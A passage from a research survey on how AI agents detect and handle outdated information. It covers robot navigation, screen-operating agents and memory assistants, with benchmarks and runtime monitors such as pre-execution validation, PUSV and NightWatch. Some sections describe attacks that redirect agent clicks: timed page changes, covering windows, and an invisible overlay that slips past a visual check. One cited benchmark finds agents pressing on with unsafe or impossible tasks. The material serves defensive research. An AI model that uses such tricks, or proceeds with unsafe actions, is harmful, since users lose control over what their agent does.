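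In one typical failure, a credit card had moved from the coffee table to a side table, and GPT-5.4-mini kept returning to the coffee table. Liang and colleagues examined 100 of the model's failures on the dynamic-tracking tasks and found that most began with an action that contradicted the record, while few came from carrying out a correct plan badly. It is less clear how often such errors matter in ordinary use. They also inspected 100 failed runs of Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B on an earlier benchmark of household tasks and blamed 18 on overlooked changes.

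### Plans that rest on a wrong guess

A plan also relies on assumptions about the world, which are usually unstated. A robot that plans to put a mug in the coffee machine assumes that the mug is clean. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents revise their plans when an image contradicts such an assumption.

The benchmark has 108 tasks in simulated kitchens, living rooms and bathrooms. At each turn, the model writes a complete plan for the rest of the task, but the simulator carries out only the first action. The model then receives new images and a brief signal of whether the action succeeded, and reconsiders its plan. In the coffee task, the agent may find that the mug is dirty and add steps for washing it. When it gets to the sink, it may find other objects in the way and have to clear them first.

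The mug was dirty from the start, and the agent learns this only after making its first plan. Nothing in these scenes goes out of date, but the agent still has to drop steps that no longer make sense, as it would after a change.

All but the weakest models succeeded more than twice as often with images as with text alone. Even when Tupini and colleagues gave the agents detailed explanations of why an action had failed, success dropped sharply without images. They contrast this with ALFWorld and EmbodiedBench, two earlier benchmarks in which agents can do about as well without images as with them. One reason they give is that the error messages in those tests often reveal what is wrong, so an agent can score well by trying things and reading the messages, without seeing the problem itself.

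The comparison shows that the models use the images. It is weaker evidence that they readily give up an old plan, because they also need the images to make a good plan. A more direct test would be to give the same model the same images with and without its earlier plan and check whether it does worse with the plan.

Looking also takes unusually little effort in *AsgardBench*. A single command brings any object into view, so the agent never has to decide whether checking something is worth a walk to another room. The c in the earlier calculation is therefore close to zero, and the agent has little reason to act on an unchecked assumption.

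Instructions can also go out of date, but in the small *CALVIN-MAX* test with revised instructions, following the old instruction to the end was not the usual failure.

### When stored information is worth relying on

An agent has two main reasons to rely on stored information even though some of it is wrong. Looking again takes time and computation, and a new image can be harder to interpret than an old note.

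*EvoNav-Bench* supports the first reason. Besides the success rate, Wang and colleagues report a score that gives full credit for reaching the target by the shortest route and less for a detour. The trusting robot scored 48.8 and the discarding robot 45.1, although they succeeded about equally often. When the robots used their own recognition, the trusting robot still scored higher, 32.5 to 29.6, even though it reached fewer targets. Memory saved enough walking to outweigh the lost successes on this score, but someone who mainly wants the robot to find the object would prefer to erase the memory.

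In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues first led each robot past the target, so that every robot with a memory could store its location. If the house then stayed the same, all four methods that kept their memories beat the discarding robot. If it changed, those four did much worse, and the trusting robot fell behind the discarding one, whose success dropped by only 2.2 points. The checking robot and MSGNav lost less than the other two methods with memories.

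More past observations do not always help, either. On 800 tasks from all parts of *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the written record plus as many past images as would fit. Its average success fell from 36.6% to 26.2%, and its time per step rose from 4.1 to 39.1 seconds. In a changing home, the extra 35 seconds also give the current observation more time to go out of date. Because the added images were old, the result is a reason not to keep everything, but an agent may still benefit from looking again.

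The second half of the frozen-lake study provides the best evidence that a flawed memory can be more useful than a fresh image. Sun and Zhang repeated the crossings but showed the current grid as a picture, with safe ice in light blue and holes nearly black. The memory was still text. This table gives the percentage of successful runs over all three levels of change, calculated from their results. Each figure covers 90 runs on only ten grids, so small differences mean little.

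| Model | No memory | All entries | Single check | Batch check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.9 | 22.2 | 37.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 91.1 | 85.6 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 14.4 | 15.6 |

GPT-4o and GLM-5.1 did clearly better with the uncorrected memory than without one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better. Without a memory, GLM-5.1 crossed the lake in more than 80% of runs when the grid was written out as text, but never when it had only the picture. A memory that is 86% to 91% correct is much more useful than a picture the model can't read. Qwen3.6-Plus could read the picture, and it did slightly worse with the uncorrected memory. Sun and Zhang give no death rates for the picture version, so the models that succeeded more often with the memory may also have fallen into more holes.

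A frozen camera image helped some robot arms in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* for a similar reason, since the old image was better than the faulty new ones. In both cases, the stored information was accurate when it was saved. The frozen-lake memory came from a program that made no mistakes, but a robot with poor vision fills its memory with errors, as the trusting robot in *EvoNav-Bench* did.

The models that most need the memory are also the least able to check it. Sun and Zhang scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it identified outdated entries, where a high score requires finding most of them with few false alarms. GLM-5.1 scored about 0.9 when it was given the grid as text, but only 0.07 when it was given a picture, compared with 0.89 for Qwen3.6-Plus. With the picture, GLM-5.1 rejected 5.0% of the "safe" entries that were still true and 4.5% of those about cells that had become holes, so the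 picture apparently did not affect its answers.

This looks like belief inertia, the tendency to keep an earlier belief after observing evidence against it, but GLM-5.1 may never have taken in the evidence. In one case, it wrote that the image clearly showed light blue ice where there was a dark hole. It reported complete confidence in all 6,400 judgments that Sun and Zhang examined, so its confidence couldn't be used to tell when to distrust the memory.

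## Can agents notice that the world has changed and revise their beliefs?

GLM-5.1's low success rate on the picture version of the frozen lake does not show whether the model ignored the new holes or failed to see them. For a change in the world to affect what an agent does, the agent must see the evidence, recognize that it conflicts with an earlier belief, update the belief and act on the update.

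Suppose a robot remembers a lamp beside the sofa, but someone has moved the lamp to the hall. The robot may look at the empty spot and mistake a shadow for the lamp. It may see bare floor without concluding that the lamp is gone. It may notice that the lamp is missing but leave the old location in its map. Or it may record the new location but still drive to the sofa, following a plan it made earlier.

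An agent that succeeds at each of the four steps 90% of the time completes all four about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). An agent that sees the evidence 66% of the time and handles everything else perfectly has the same success rate. The second agent would benefit from better vision but not from better memory.

Researchers can't observe a model's belief directly, so they ask the model to draw a map, answer a question or do something that depends on the belief. These tests don't always give consistent results.

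### Does the agent look again?

An agent has to keep looking to notice that something has changed. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) studied when language-model agents spend energy to get information. The agents cross a grid, collect three key fragments and leave through a door. They always see the 5 × 5 block of cells around them, sometimes with errors. They can also spend energy to scan a wider area for one step or to measure nearby cells whose contents are still hidden.

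Every 25 steps, conditions can shift so that movements fail more often or use more energy. Every 50 steps, the agent jumps to another place. After 100 steps, its actions become less reliable. Dangerous cells can spread at any time.

GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps and then almost stopped, although the shifts continued. They succeeded in 22% to 50% of episodes, depending on the model and the size of the grid. Qwen3-235B used its energy to try unknown tiles and almost never succeeded. GPT-5 mini gathered the most information at the start and needed the fewest steps when it succeeded, but it did not have the highest success rate.

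This suggests that the agents check their surroundings as preparation, and seldom in response to a change. It does not prove that they should have checked more, because a scan reveals more of the map but can't reveal that movements now fail more often. The agent learns that by moving. The later steps also come only from episodes the agent had not yet finished, so they overrepresent runs that were going badly. A clearer test would compare how often agents checked just before and just after each shift.

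Agents may check more when they can see that something is uncertain. In a small side test with five episodes per setting, GPT-5 mini's average use of the measuring action rose from 0 to 2.6 as the share of hidden cells grew. The map marks hidden cells with a symbol, whereas an outdated belief looks the same as a correct one.

### Seeing a change in text and in images

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents look twice. An agent explores three connected rooms containing 12 objects. It can go to an object it sees, turn on the spot and look. The same rooms come in a text version, where the agent reads descriptions such as "chair is front-left and near", and a visual version, where it receives images.

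After the first exploration, a program moves or turns four of the objects. The agent keeps its record of the first visit, explores again and reports which objects changed and how. Because its task is to report changes, it knows there are some to look for, which a robot in a home usually wouldn't.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, text | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
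| Identifying turned objects | 97.9 | 14.3 | 98.7 | 23.9 |
| Identifying moved objects | 98.4 | 68.0 | 98.8 | 82.5 |
| Correctness of new orientation | 89.5 | 16.7 | 91.8 | 30.3 |
| Correctness of new position | 69.7 | 42.9 | 72.9 | 63.1 |
| Belief inertia, orientation | 5.5 | 68.9 | 7.9 | 51.1 |
| Belief inertia, position | 12.5 | 34.7 | 5.7 | 14.4 |
| Steps in the second exploration | 6.92 | 13.06 | 7.79 | 10.29 |
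| Steps after seeing the last changed object | 0.55 | 6.20 | 0.18 | 3.23 |

All rows except the last two are percentages. The identification figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of real changes the agent found with the share of its reports that were right. GPT-5.2 found nearly every turned object when it read about the rooms, but few when it saw pictures.

The text results show that both models can compare a new observation with an old record and recognize a conflict. In the visual version, much of the trouble starts before that comparison, because the models often can't tell which way an object faces and so can't notice that someone has turned it. When an object first came into view, GPT-5.2 gave its orientation correctly in 33.5% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 43.8%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possible directions.

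Looking for longer didn't solve this. GPT-5.2 continued for 6.2 steps on average after the last changed object came into view, so it usually had an image of every change, but it still missed most of the rotated objects.

### Working out what changed between two screens

An agent that operates a computer often has to compare screenshots. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, July 2026) tests this skill on its own, using recordings of people doing office tasks on a Linux desktop. It covers eight models, most of them from families that do well at operating computers.

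In 463 cases, the model receives three shuffled screenshots, taken seconds or minutes apart, and has to put them in chronological order. In 105 of these cases, one screenshot comes from a different recording. The model has to reject it and order the other two, without any warning that a screenshot may not belong. Random answers would be right 8.3% of the time.

Gemini 3.6 Flash did best, getting 65.1% of the ordinary sets and 65.7% of the sets with a foreign screenshot right. Claude Opus 4.8 spotted the foreign screenshot in 97.1% of cases, but in only 51.4% did it also order the remaining two correctly. When it rejected the right screenshot, it therefore got the order right about 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Recognizing that a screen doesn't belong is apparently much easier than telling which of two related screens is newer.

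Describing the task to the models improved their rejection of the foreign screenshot by 6.9 points on average but lowered their accuracy on the ordinary sets by 2.2 points. In 38% to 46% of their failures, GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 just repeated the order in which they received the images.

The other 1,550 cases show the screen just before and just after an action, and the model has to identify what the person did. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best overall score, with an F1 of 0.96 for clicks, 0.75 for drags and 0.66 for keyboard commands. It identified the exact keys in 46.4% of the keyboard cases. A command such as saving a file can change almost nothing on the screen.

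An agent at work normally has more information than these tests provide, because its screenshots arrive in order and it knows its own last action. Pillai and colleagues note that the best agents now complete more than 85% of the tasks in a revised version of OSWorld, so imperfect answers on these tests don't prevent success. The weakness is more likely to matter when something other than the agent changes the screen. In the AgentHijack tests, after something else closed a window, UI-TARS-1.5-7B mistook the change for the result of its own action.

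### When page structure and pixels disagree

Agents that read both the DOM and a screenshot can receive conflicting information about a page. The DOM text may list a Continue button that is ready to click, while a newer screenshot shows a notice covering it. Su and colleagues cite a study which found that agents trusted outdated page structure over a current screenshot, and that they rarely recovered after acting on an outdated screen.

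A plausible explanation is that models use text more easily than images, as they did in *Theory of Space*. If so, relying on text works well while the text and images are both current, but it makes the agent ignore the better evidence when the text is older.

Always trusting the screenshot would be no better, because the DOM may be newer, and a page can change what a button does without changing how the button looks. The agent needs to know when it received each one, and if they conflict, it has to capture both again.

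### How to calculate belief inertia

An agent can recognize that something has changed and still update its belief too little. Zhang and colleagues measure this by asking the model for a map before and after the second exploration. For each moved object, b_old is the position on the first map, b_new the position on the second map, and g the object's true new position. The calculation uses two arrows that start at the true position:

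v = b_old − g

e = b_new − g

The arrow v points to the old belief, and e points to the updated one. Positional inertia is

s = cos θ · exp(−‖b_new − b_old‖² / 2σ²)

where θ is the angle between the arrows. The cosine is 1 if the remaining error points straight back to the old position and −1 if it points the opposite way. The second factor shrinks as the new belief moves away from the old one. σ is the model's typical error in placing objects that have not moved.

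For example, a model believes that a lamp is at 0 on a line, but the lamp is now at 4, and σ is 2. If the model moves its belief only to 1, its error is still toward the old position, and s = exp(−1/8), or 0.88. If it moves its belief to 3, s falls to 0.32. If it doesn't move its belief at all, s is 1. The table gives the scores as percentages.

Zhang and colleagues expect an unbiased model to score about zero, but this holds only if objects move far compared with σ. Suppose an object moves by 2σ and the old belief has no influence on the model's new guesses, which miss the true position by σ, half of them towards the old place and half away from it. The guesses towards the old place score exp(−1/2), or 0.61, and the others score −exp(−9/2), or −0.01, so the average is 0.30. If the object moves by 4σ instead, the average is below 0.01.

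Models place objects less accurately from images than from text, so larger random errors could explain part of the rise in GPT-5.2's positional inertia from 12.5% to 34.7%.

Orientation inertia is the share of turned objects for which the model gives the same direction before and after the turn, whether or not the first answer was right. At the end of an ordinary exploration with images, GPT-5.2's map had the correct orientation for only 20.2% of objects, and Gemini 3 Pro's for 32.2%. So most of the answers that the models repeated were probably wrong from the start.

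A model that guesses at random among four directions repeats its answer 25% of the time, while one that always gives the same answer for an unclear picture repeats it every time. GPT-5.2's 68.9% repetition rate therefore doesn't show that an old memory overrode a clear view. Repeating the second exploration without the record of the first would help distinguish the effect of memory from a consistent response to unclear pictures, because memory can't be the cause if the same answers come back.

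The models also lost correct beliefs when nothing had changed. After each step of exploration, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the model placed the objects it had already seen at least as well as before. With images, GPT-5.2 passed 56.4% of these checks and Gemini 3 Pro passed 62.0%. Telling a model to give more weight to new images might therefore reduce its inertia but make it overwrite more beliefs that are still true.

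### Reading a belief from answer probabilities

*Theory of Space* relies on the map a model writes when asked for one. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) instead use the probabilities the model assigns to the answers "yes" and "no". They study agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household described entirely in text, so errors in visual perception can't explain the failures. In one example, the agent reads that there is a knife on the table, then writes that it still needs to find a knife and goes to search for one.

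To probe a belief, Wang and colleagues append a question to the agent's history, such as whether a key is in a box. They then read the scores (logits) that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its first word:

s = ℓ_yes − ℓ_no

Some questions invite a "yes" whatever has happened. Wang and colleagues therefore ask the same question with an empty history, call the result b, and subtract it:

β = s − b

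Finally, they multiply β by 1 if the true answer is yes and by −1 if it is no. A positive result means the belief agrees with the world, and a larger number means greater confidence.

Researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent's next thought ignored what it had just read. They measured the agents' beliefs on a scale where zero is halfway between right and wrong. The beliefs were near zero before the agents acted, but strongly wrong after they acted and before the result arrived. Reading the result improved the beliefs slightly but left them wrong. The agents thus seemed to hold on to an expectation they had formed a moment earlier.

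When Wang and colleagues cut the history to the last two turns, which still included the neglected observation, the agents ignored it in 95% of the cases, so long histories were not the main cause of the neglect.

The 100 cases don't show how common the problem is, because Wang and colleagues selected cases in which the agent neglected an observation. The cases also involve feedback on the agent's own actions. Nobody else moved anything in these households, so the results are indirect evidence about how an agent would react to an outside change.

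### Do the probes measure what drives the action?

A model's answer to an added probe question may not reflect the information it uses to choose its next action. In one of two tests of this, Wang and colleagues compared the probe answers with the agent's next written thought in 100 sampled cases. The answers matched 96% of the thoughts that implied "no" and 92% of those that implied "yes".

This shows that the probe predicts what the agent will write next. It is weaker evidence about causes, since the same model produces both the answer and the thought from nearly the same text. The correction for question bias can also count a model as believing "no" when it would still answer "yes". For example, if a model favours "yes" by 2.5 with an empty history and by 1.0 with the real one, the corrected value is −1.5, which counts as a belief in "no".

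The other test is to change the belief and see whether the agent's behavior changes. Wang and colleagues added a correct description of the household to the agent's history. The probed beliefs became correct, and the agents completed more of their tasks, so the missing information had probably caused failures. But the added text also repeats the crucial fact in a prominent place and may supply others, so the change in the probed belief may not be what improved performance. A stronger test would alter the internal signal that the probe reads and leave the text unchanged.

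A model's written map also leaves out or distorts some of what the model can use. The models answered about 95% of spatial questions correctly when Zhang and colleagues gave them a correct map. When they had to write their own map before answering, they did slightly worse than when they answered directly. The written maps still carry information, because both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to answer better when their own maps were more accurate, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.65.

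### Making the agent compare expectation and observation

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU). Before each new action, the agent writes what it expected its last action to do, compares this with what it observed, and then writes a short summary of where it is, what it is holding and what it knows about the objects it needs. This summary replaces most of the earlier history.

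In the knife example, the agent would write that it had expected no knife on the table, that the observation lists one, and that the knife's location is now known. It would then plan to pick up the knife.

Wang and colleagues used EVU both as an instruction to a large model and as a format for training small ones. The table gives percentage success rates without and with EVU on tasks in settings where the trained agents had not practised.

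| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, instructions only | 47.6 / 49.8 | 12.8 / 13.6 | 57.8 / 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on demonstrations | 50.7 / 56.7 | 20.0 / 34.4 | 13.7 / 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning | 70.8 / 79.1 | 24.8 / 36.0 | 52.8 / 70.8 |

Across all the comparisons, EVU added about 3 points when it was only an instruction and about 10 when it was part of the training. The gains for DeepSeek V3.2 in the table could be due to chance, since 2.2 points on ALFWorld is about three of 134 tasks, but the gains for the small trained models are much larger.

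Extra writing alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit of EVU. When DeepSeek V3.2 had to reflect several times instead of using EVU, it wrote more but succeeded in only 46.3% of the ALFWorld tasks. In a test with Qwen2.5-3B, the agent with EVU needed 18.2 turns, compared with 20.4 for an ordinary agent, and processed about a quarter less text per task.

Shortening the history may contribute more to EVU's gain than Wang and colleagues suggest. On ScienceWorld, they compared EVU with MEM1, a method that summarizes the history but doesn't compare expectations with observations. MEM1 reached 64.9% and EVU 70.8%. The small model trained by reinforcement learning scored 52.8% without either method. If MEM1's result came from that same model, summarizing accounts for about two thirds of EVU's gain.

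It is also doubtful that the agent makes a real prediction. In the published formulas and instructions, the model already has the new observation when it writes what it expected, so it may adjust that account to fit. If the agent wrote down its prediction before acting, it could not do this, and a later mismatch would be clearer evidence that something outside its control had changed.

### Knowing that a fact is outdated and acting on it

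*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests recognizing a change separately from acting on it. It covers text assistants that remember conversations with a user, not robots or screen agents. Each of its 400 scenarios has a history of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words), in which a later remark implies, without stating, that an earlier one is outdated.

In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact. For instance, a user who has said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up the utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, the later remark gives a different fact that affects the first. For instance, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions that they have broken a leg.

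Chao and colleagues ask three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all. One is a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. Another is based on the old fact, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request that depends on the new fact, such as one for a commuting plan for the week. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of correct responses when both remarks concern the same fact, and the second is the percentage when the new fact affects a different one.

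| System | Direct question | Question that assumes the old fact | Request that depends on the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 |
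| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 |

Qwen3.5-27B recognized an outdated fact in 76% of the simpler cases when asked about it, but accounted for the new fact in only 39% of the requests that depended on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a memory system, had a similar but smaller gap.

However, the four steps don't always form a strict sequence. When the new fact affected a different fact, GPT-5.4 did better on requests (17%) than on direct questions (9%). A model may suggest a taxi because the user has a broken leg, without connecting the injury to the earlier remark about cycling.

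Nearly every system failed when the question assumed the old fact. These failures could come from outdated beliefs or from going along with the user's request. A model may register the broken leg and still write the bicycle maintenance plan, because the user asked for one and the bicycle still exists. The mistake can matter more for an agent. If someone tells a robot to fetch the lamp beside the sofa after the lamp has gone, the request also assumes an old fact, and the robot should be able to say that the lamp is no longer there.

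Some of the conflicts are also open to dispute. In one example, a bark scorpion in the user's boot, driven indoors by dry heat, counts as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be travelling. Experts reviewed all the scenarios, but a model that gives an uncertain answer in such a case has not necessarily failed to revise an old belief.

Chao and colleagues traced some failures to when the new remark enters the memory. LightMem, a memory system, stores remarks and retrieves those that seem relevant to a question. When a new remark arrived, LightMem found the outdated one among its closest matches in 60.5% of cases. It marked only 3.3% of those outdated remarks as needing an update, so the rest stayed in memory alongside the new ones. When a request depended on the new fact, LightMem retrieved the new remark in 67.8% of cases, but the model still failed in 78.6%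 of those.

In response, Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM, which settles the conflict as soon as new information arrives. For each stored fact that the news might affect, a model decides whether to keep it, mark it as outdated, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. It also checks facts on related subjects, such as the entry about commuting after news of an injury. CUPMEM bases its answers only on facts still marked as current.

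CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's score on direct questions to about 90%, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's average. On requests, its scores rose only to 32% and 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 71% and 55%. GPT-4o-mini could now recognize most outdated facts but often failed to apply the new ones, so even with an accurate memory, performance still depends heavily on the model that plans the response. CUPMEM's designers also made the benchmark, so its lead needs to be confirmed on other tests.

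The available evidence about this last step is less precise for agents that operate computers. Pillai and colleagues cite *BLIND-ACT*, a benchmark of 90 desktop tasks, in which agents carried on in 60% to 90% of situations that were ambiguous, unsafe or impossible. That range alone doesn't show how often agents missed the problem and how often they noticed it but went ahead anyway.

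## Which checks and monitors reduce errors from stale information, and what do they cost?

A program can check the page again just before an agent clicks. If the page has changed since the agent looked at it, the program cancels the click and lets the agent or the user decide what to do. Jiang and colleagues call this pre-execution validation. It needs no change to the agent's model, but the program has to work out which changes matter. If it reacts to every change, it cancels clicks that would have been fine, and each unnecessary cancellation requires another round of reasoning.

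### Recording changes to a web page

Jiang and colleagues' monitor starts when the agent observes the page and keeps running while the model computes. It uses two functions built into browsers. MutationObserver records when an element appears, disappears or changes its text, and when certain attributes change, such as the address behind a link or whether a button is disabled. ResizeObserver records when a visible element changes size. Just before the click, the program reads these records and lets the click go ahead only if they are empty. Otherwise, it cancels the click and alerts the user.

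The researchers added the monitor to OpenAI's sample agent, which had failed all 14 DynWeb tasks. They ran each task ten times and counted a task as failed if the agent acted on outdated information in any run. With the monitor, it never did. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions had no measurable effect, because the agent still chose its action from the old observation. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

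In this set-up, about 0.13 seconds still pass between the last check and the click. If one harmful change arrives per minute on average, the chance of one occurring is about 15% in a ten-second gap and about 0.2% in a 0.13-second gap.

An attacker can try to time a change to fall within the window. If the attacker knows only that the agent takes between 10 and 15 seconds to plan, the best chance of success under a simple model is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. Jiang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 changes at a fixed moment and 1,000 at random moments. The attack succeeded twice with fixed timing and three times with random timing, well below the model's estimate.

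Jiang and colleagues report how often the agent made the mistake, but not how many tasks it went on to complete. This omission matters in the share-price task because the record will contain a new entry nearly every time the agent is ready to answer. In those cases, the agent avoids reporting an old price only because the monitor stops it from reporting any price. They acknowledge that advertisement refreshes can also cause needless pauses and alerts, but give no false-alarm rate.

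### Comparing pixels and windows

A page monitor can't detect a desktop window that opens in front of the browser. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* proposes a check for that case, called PUSV (pre-execution UI state verification). It takes a new screenshot before each click and cancels the click if any of three tests detects a change:

- The square of 160 × 160 pixels around the click has a structural similarity below 0.92 to the same square in the old screenshot, where 1 means identical.
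- More than 0.2% of the pixels outside that square have clearly changed in brightness.
- A new window has opened with a word such as "warning" or "alert" in its title.

The table shows what happened to Claude Opus 4.6's clicks in 45 trials of each kind without PUSV and 45 with it.

| What changed after the screenshot | Clicks redirected without PUSV | Clicks cancelled with PUSV |
|---|---|---|
| A window covered the whole screen | 30 | 45 |
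| A window covered the button | 45 | 45 |
| A dialog opened in the middle of the screen | 0 | 45 |
| A banner opened in a corner | 0 | 45 |
| An invisible layer covered the page | 45 | 1 |

PUSV cancelled every click in the first four rows, which gives the published interception rate of 100% over 180 trials. But the 45 cancellations in the corner banner trials were false alarms by the validity test, because the banner had not redirected any clicks without PUSV.

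The preprint reports no false alarms in 30 trials in which nobody interfered with the screen, but with so few trials the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. The trials also took place on a quiet desktop, where less than 0.05% of the pixels changed per second. On a 1920 × 1080 screen, the 0.2% limit equals an area of about 64 × 64 pixels, so a single rotating advertisement can easily exceed it.

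The size of a change on the screen is a poor guide to its importance. When a ticket goes from $500 to $700, only one digit changes, and PUSV will probably allow the click if the price is far from the buy button.

A visual check could not detect the invisible layer in the last row. PUSV cancelled one of these 45 clicks, and only because an unrelated browser animation changed enough pixels. A page monitor might do better, since the layer is part of the page, but Jiang and colleagues did not test theirs on such a layer. The attributes they list for monitoring also do not include the style setting that switched the layer on.

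The two studies also report different delays for the check. The preprint gives less than 0.1 seconds per action, while Su and colleagues, who rebuilt PUSV for their own study, measured 1.4 seconds per checked click. Most of that time went into taking the screenshot and retrieving the system's list of windows, so the delay probably depends more on the set-up than on the check's comparison step.

### Using the time between screenshots

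When a program checks a click just before carrying it out, the model has already spent several seconds on the old screen. The check also can't recover a message that appeared and closed during those seconds. AOI, the method Li and Shi tested on DynaCU-Bench, addresses these missed messages.

According to Su and colleagues, AOI captures three frames per second between steps. It selects frames that differ enough from earlier ones and attaches them, with a short description, to the agent's next observation. The agent can then read an error message that has already disappeared. But the agent gets these frames only with its next observation, so AOI can't stop the model from reasoning about an outdated screen or cancel a click that no longer makes sense.

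Pre-compiled policy trees use the idle time differently. While the screen is still, a large model works out what the agent should do if certain changes happen. If one of those changes happens, a program carries out the prepared action without waiting for the model. This should work best when the possible events are few and predictable, as in a simple game. If an unforeseen pop-up appears, the tree contains no suitable action, and the agent has to reason as usual. Su and colleagues also point out that the method uses the same large model to observe the screen, which makes continuous watching expensive.

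### How NightWatch works

Su and colleagues' own system, NightWatch (November 2026), gives the watching to a separate model with only 0.8 billion parameters. This watcher never chooses what the agent does. It answers fixed questions about the screen, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or whether the element the agent wants to click is still there. It gives each answer as a probability, and ordinary program code compares the probabilities with fixed limits. The code can intervene in three ways:

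- **Interrupt.** While the agent's model is reasoning, the watcher looks for a new dialog, an error message or a change of page. If the probability of any of these reaches 50%, the program stops the model and starts the step again with a new screenshot.
- **Void.** Just before an action, the watcher compares the target area with the same area in the agent's screenshot. If the probability that the target has gone, changed or been covered reaches 80%, or a new dialog is that likely, the program discards the action.
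- **Wake.** After an action, the program ends the wait once the screen has been still for 0.3 seconds, the watcher is at least 99% sure that it has settled, and it probably isn't loading.

In one test, the agent had to hit moles that popped up in different holes. It saw a mole in the central hole but took about five seconds to produce the click, and by then the mole had moved. NightWatch discarded the click and gave the agent a new screenshot, and the agent hit the mole in its new position. The ordinary agent failed all three runs of this task, while the agent with NightWatch solved it each time.

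Waking the agent at the right moment is hard because a page can pause while it loads. Su and colleagues therefore trained the watcher partly on recordings, which showed whether a still screen later changed. A still screen counted as settled only if it stayed unchanged for another second. They tested the watcher on screens from held-out recordings, taken 0.3 seconds after actions that had not yet changed the screen. It would have woken the agent on 183 of the 196 screens that were final and on 1 of the 201 that were not.

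### A formula for wasted time

Su and colleagues express the time wasted in one step as

W = I + c(P + S)

The idle time I is how long the agent waits after the screen is ready, or zero if it looks before then. P is 1 if the agent looks before the screen is ready, S is 1 if its action is stale, and each is otherwise 0. The constant c is the time lost on a step spoiled in either way.

An agent that always waits two seconds after a click wastes 0.8 seconds if the page is ready after 1.2 seconds. If the page needs five seconds, the agent sees a half-loaded page and may waste a whole step, perhaps ten seconds. A longer wait would avoid the half-loaded page but waste more time when pages load quickly. In ordinary runs on OSWorld, the screen took a median of 1.2 seconds to settle after an action, but the slowest 1% of cases took about 16 seconds or more, so no fixed wait suits every step.

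Wake reduces I and P, while interrupt and void reduce S. The watcher adds a short delay before it can confirm that a screen has settled. If every page took the same time to load, a well-chosen fixed wait would be better.

### What NightWatch changed on an ordinary desktop

Su and colleagues tested four methods on 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, running each task three times. The agent used MiMo-V2.6-Flash and received only screenshots.

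| Measure | Ordinary agent | AOI | PUSV | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.3% | 63.0% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Steps counted as stale | 17.4% | 8.9% | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Steps based on an unfinished screen | 9.6% | 3.5% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Time per task outside the model's reasoning | 197 s | 266 s | 219 s | 133 s |
| Total time per task | 666 s | 789 s | 701 s | 615 s |
| Cost of model calls per task | 2.10¢ | 3.18¢ | 2.21¢ | 2.16¢ |

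NightWatch halved the share of stale steps, but success hardly changed. One reason for the mismatch is that the researchers couldn't tell from the logs whether an action was still valid. They instead counted a step as stale if any significant part of the screen changed before the action, even a part unrelated to it. When they counted only changes at the target, NightWatch reduced the share from 1.2% to 0.8% of targeted actions, so few clicks on these desktop tasks were at risk even without it. AOI's results support this reading, since it reduced stale steps almost as much as NightWatch but had the lowest success.

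The clearer benefit is speed. NightWatch cut the time spent outside the model's reasoning by a third with MiMo-V2.6-Flash and by 41% with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, and neither reduction is likely to be due to chance. NightWatch interrupted the model only about once every two tasks and voided about three actions per hundred tasks, so most of the time saved came from shorter waits. Total time fell by only 8% with MiMo-V2.6-Flash because reasoning took up most of each task. The watcher also needs its own graphics card, which the cost of model calls doesn't include.

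### What it changed on moving pages

Stale clicks should matter more on DynaCU-Bench, where the content keeps moving. Su and colleagues used the 49 tasks that need no sound and again ran each three times. The table gives success rates and their standard deviations across runs.

| Method | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 39.5% ± 4.2 | 34.7% ± 5.4 |
| AOI | 37.4% ± 4.2 | 34.0% ± 2.4 |
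| PUSV | 33.3% ± 4.2 | 32.0% ± 6.2 |
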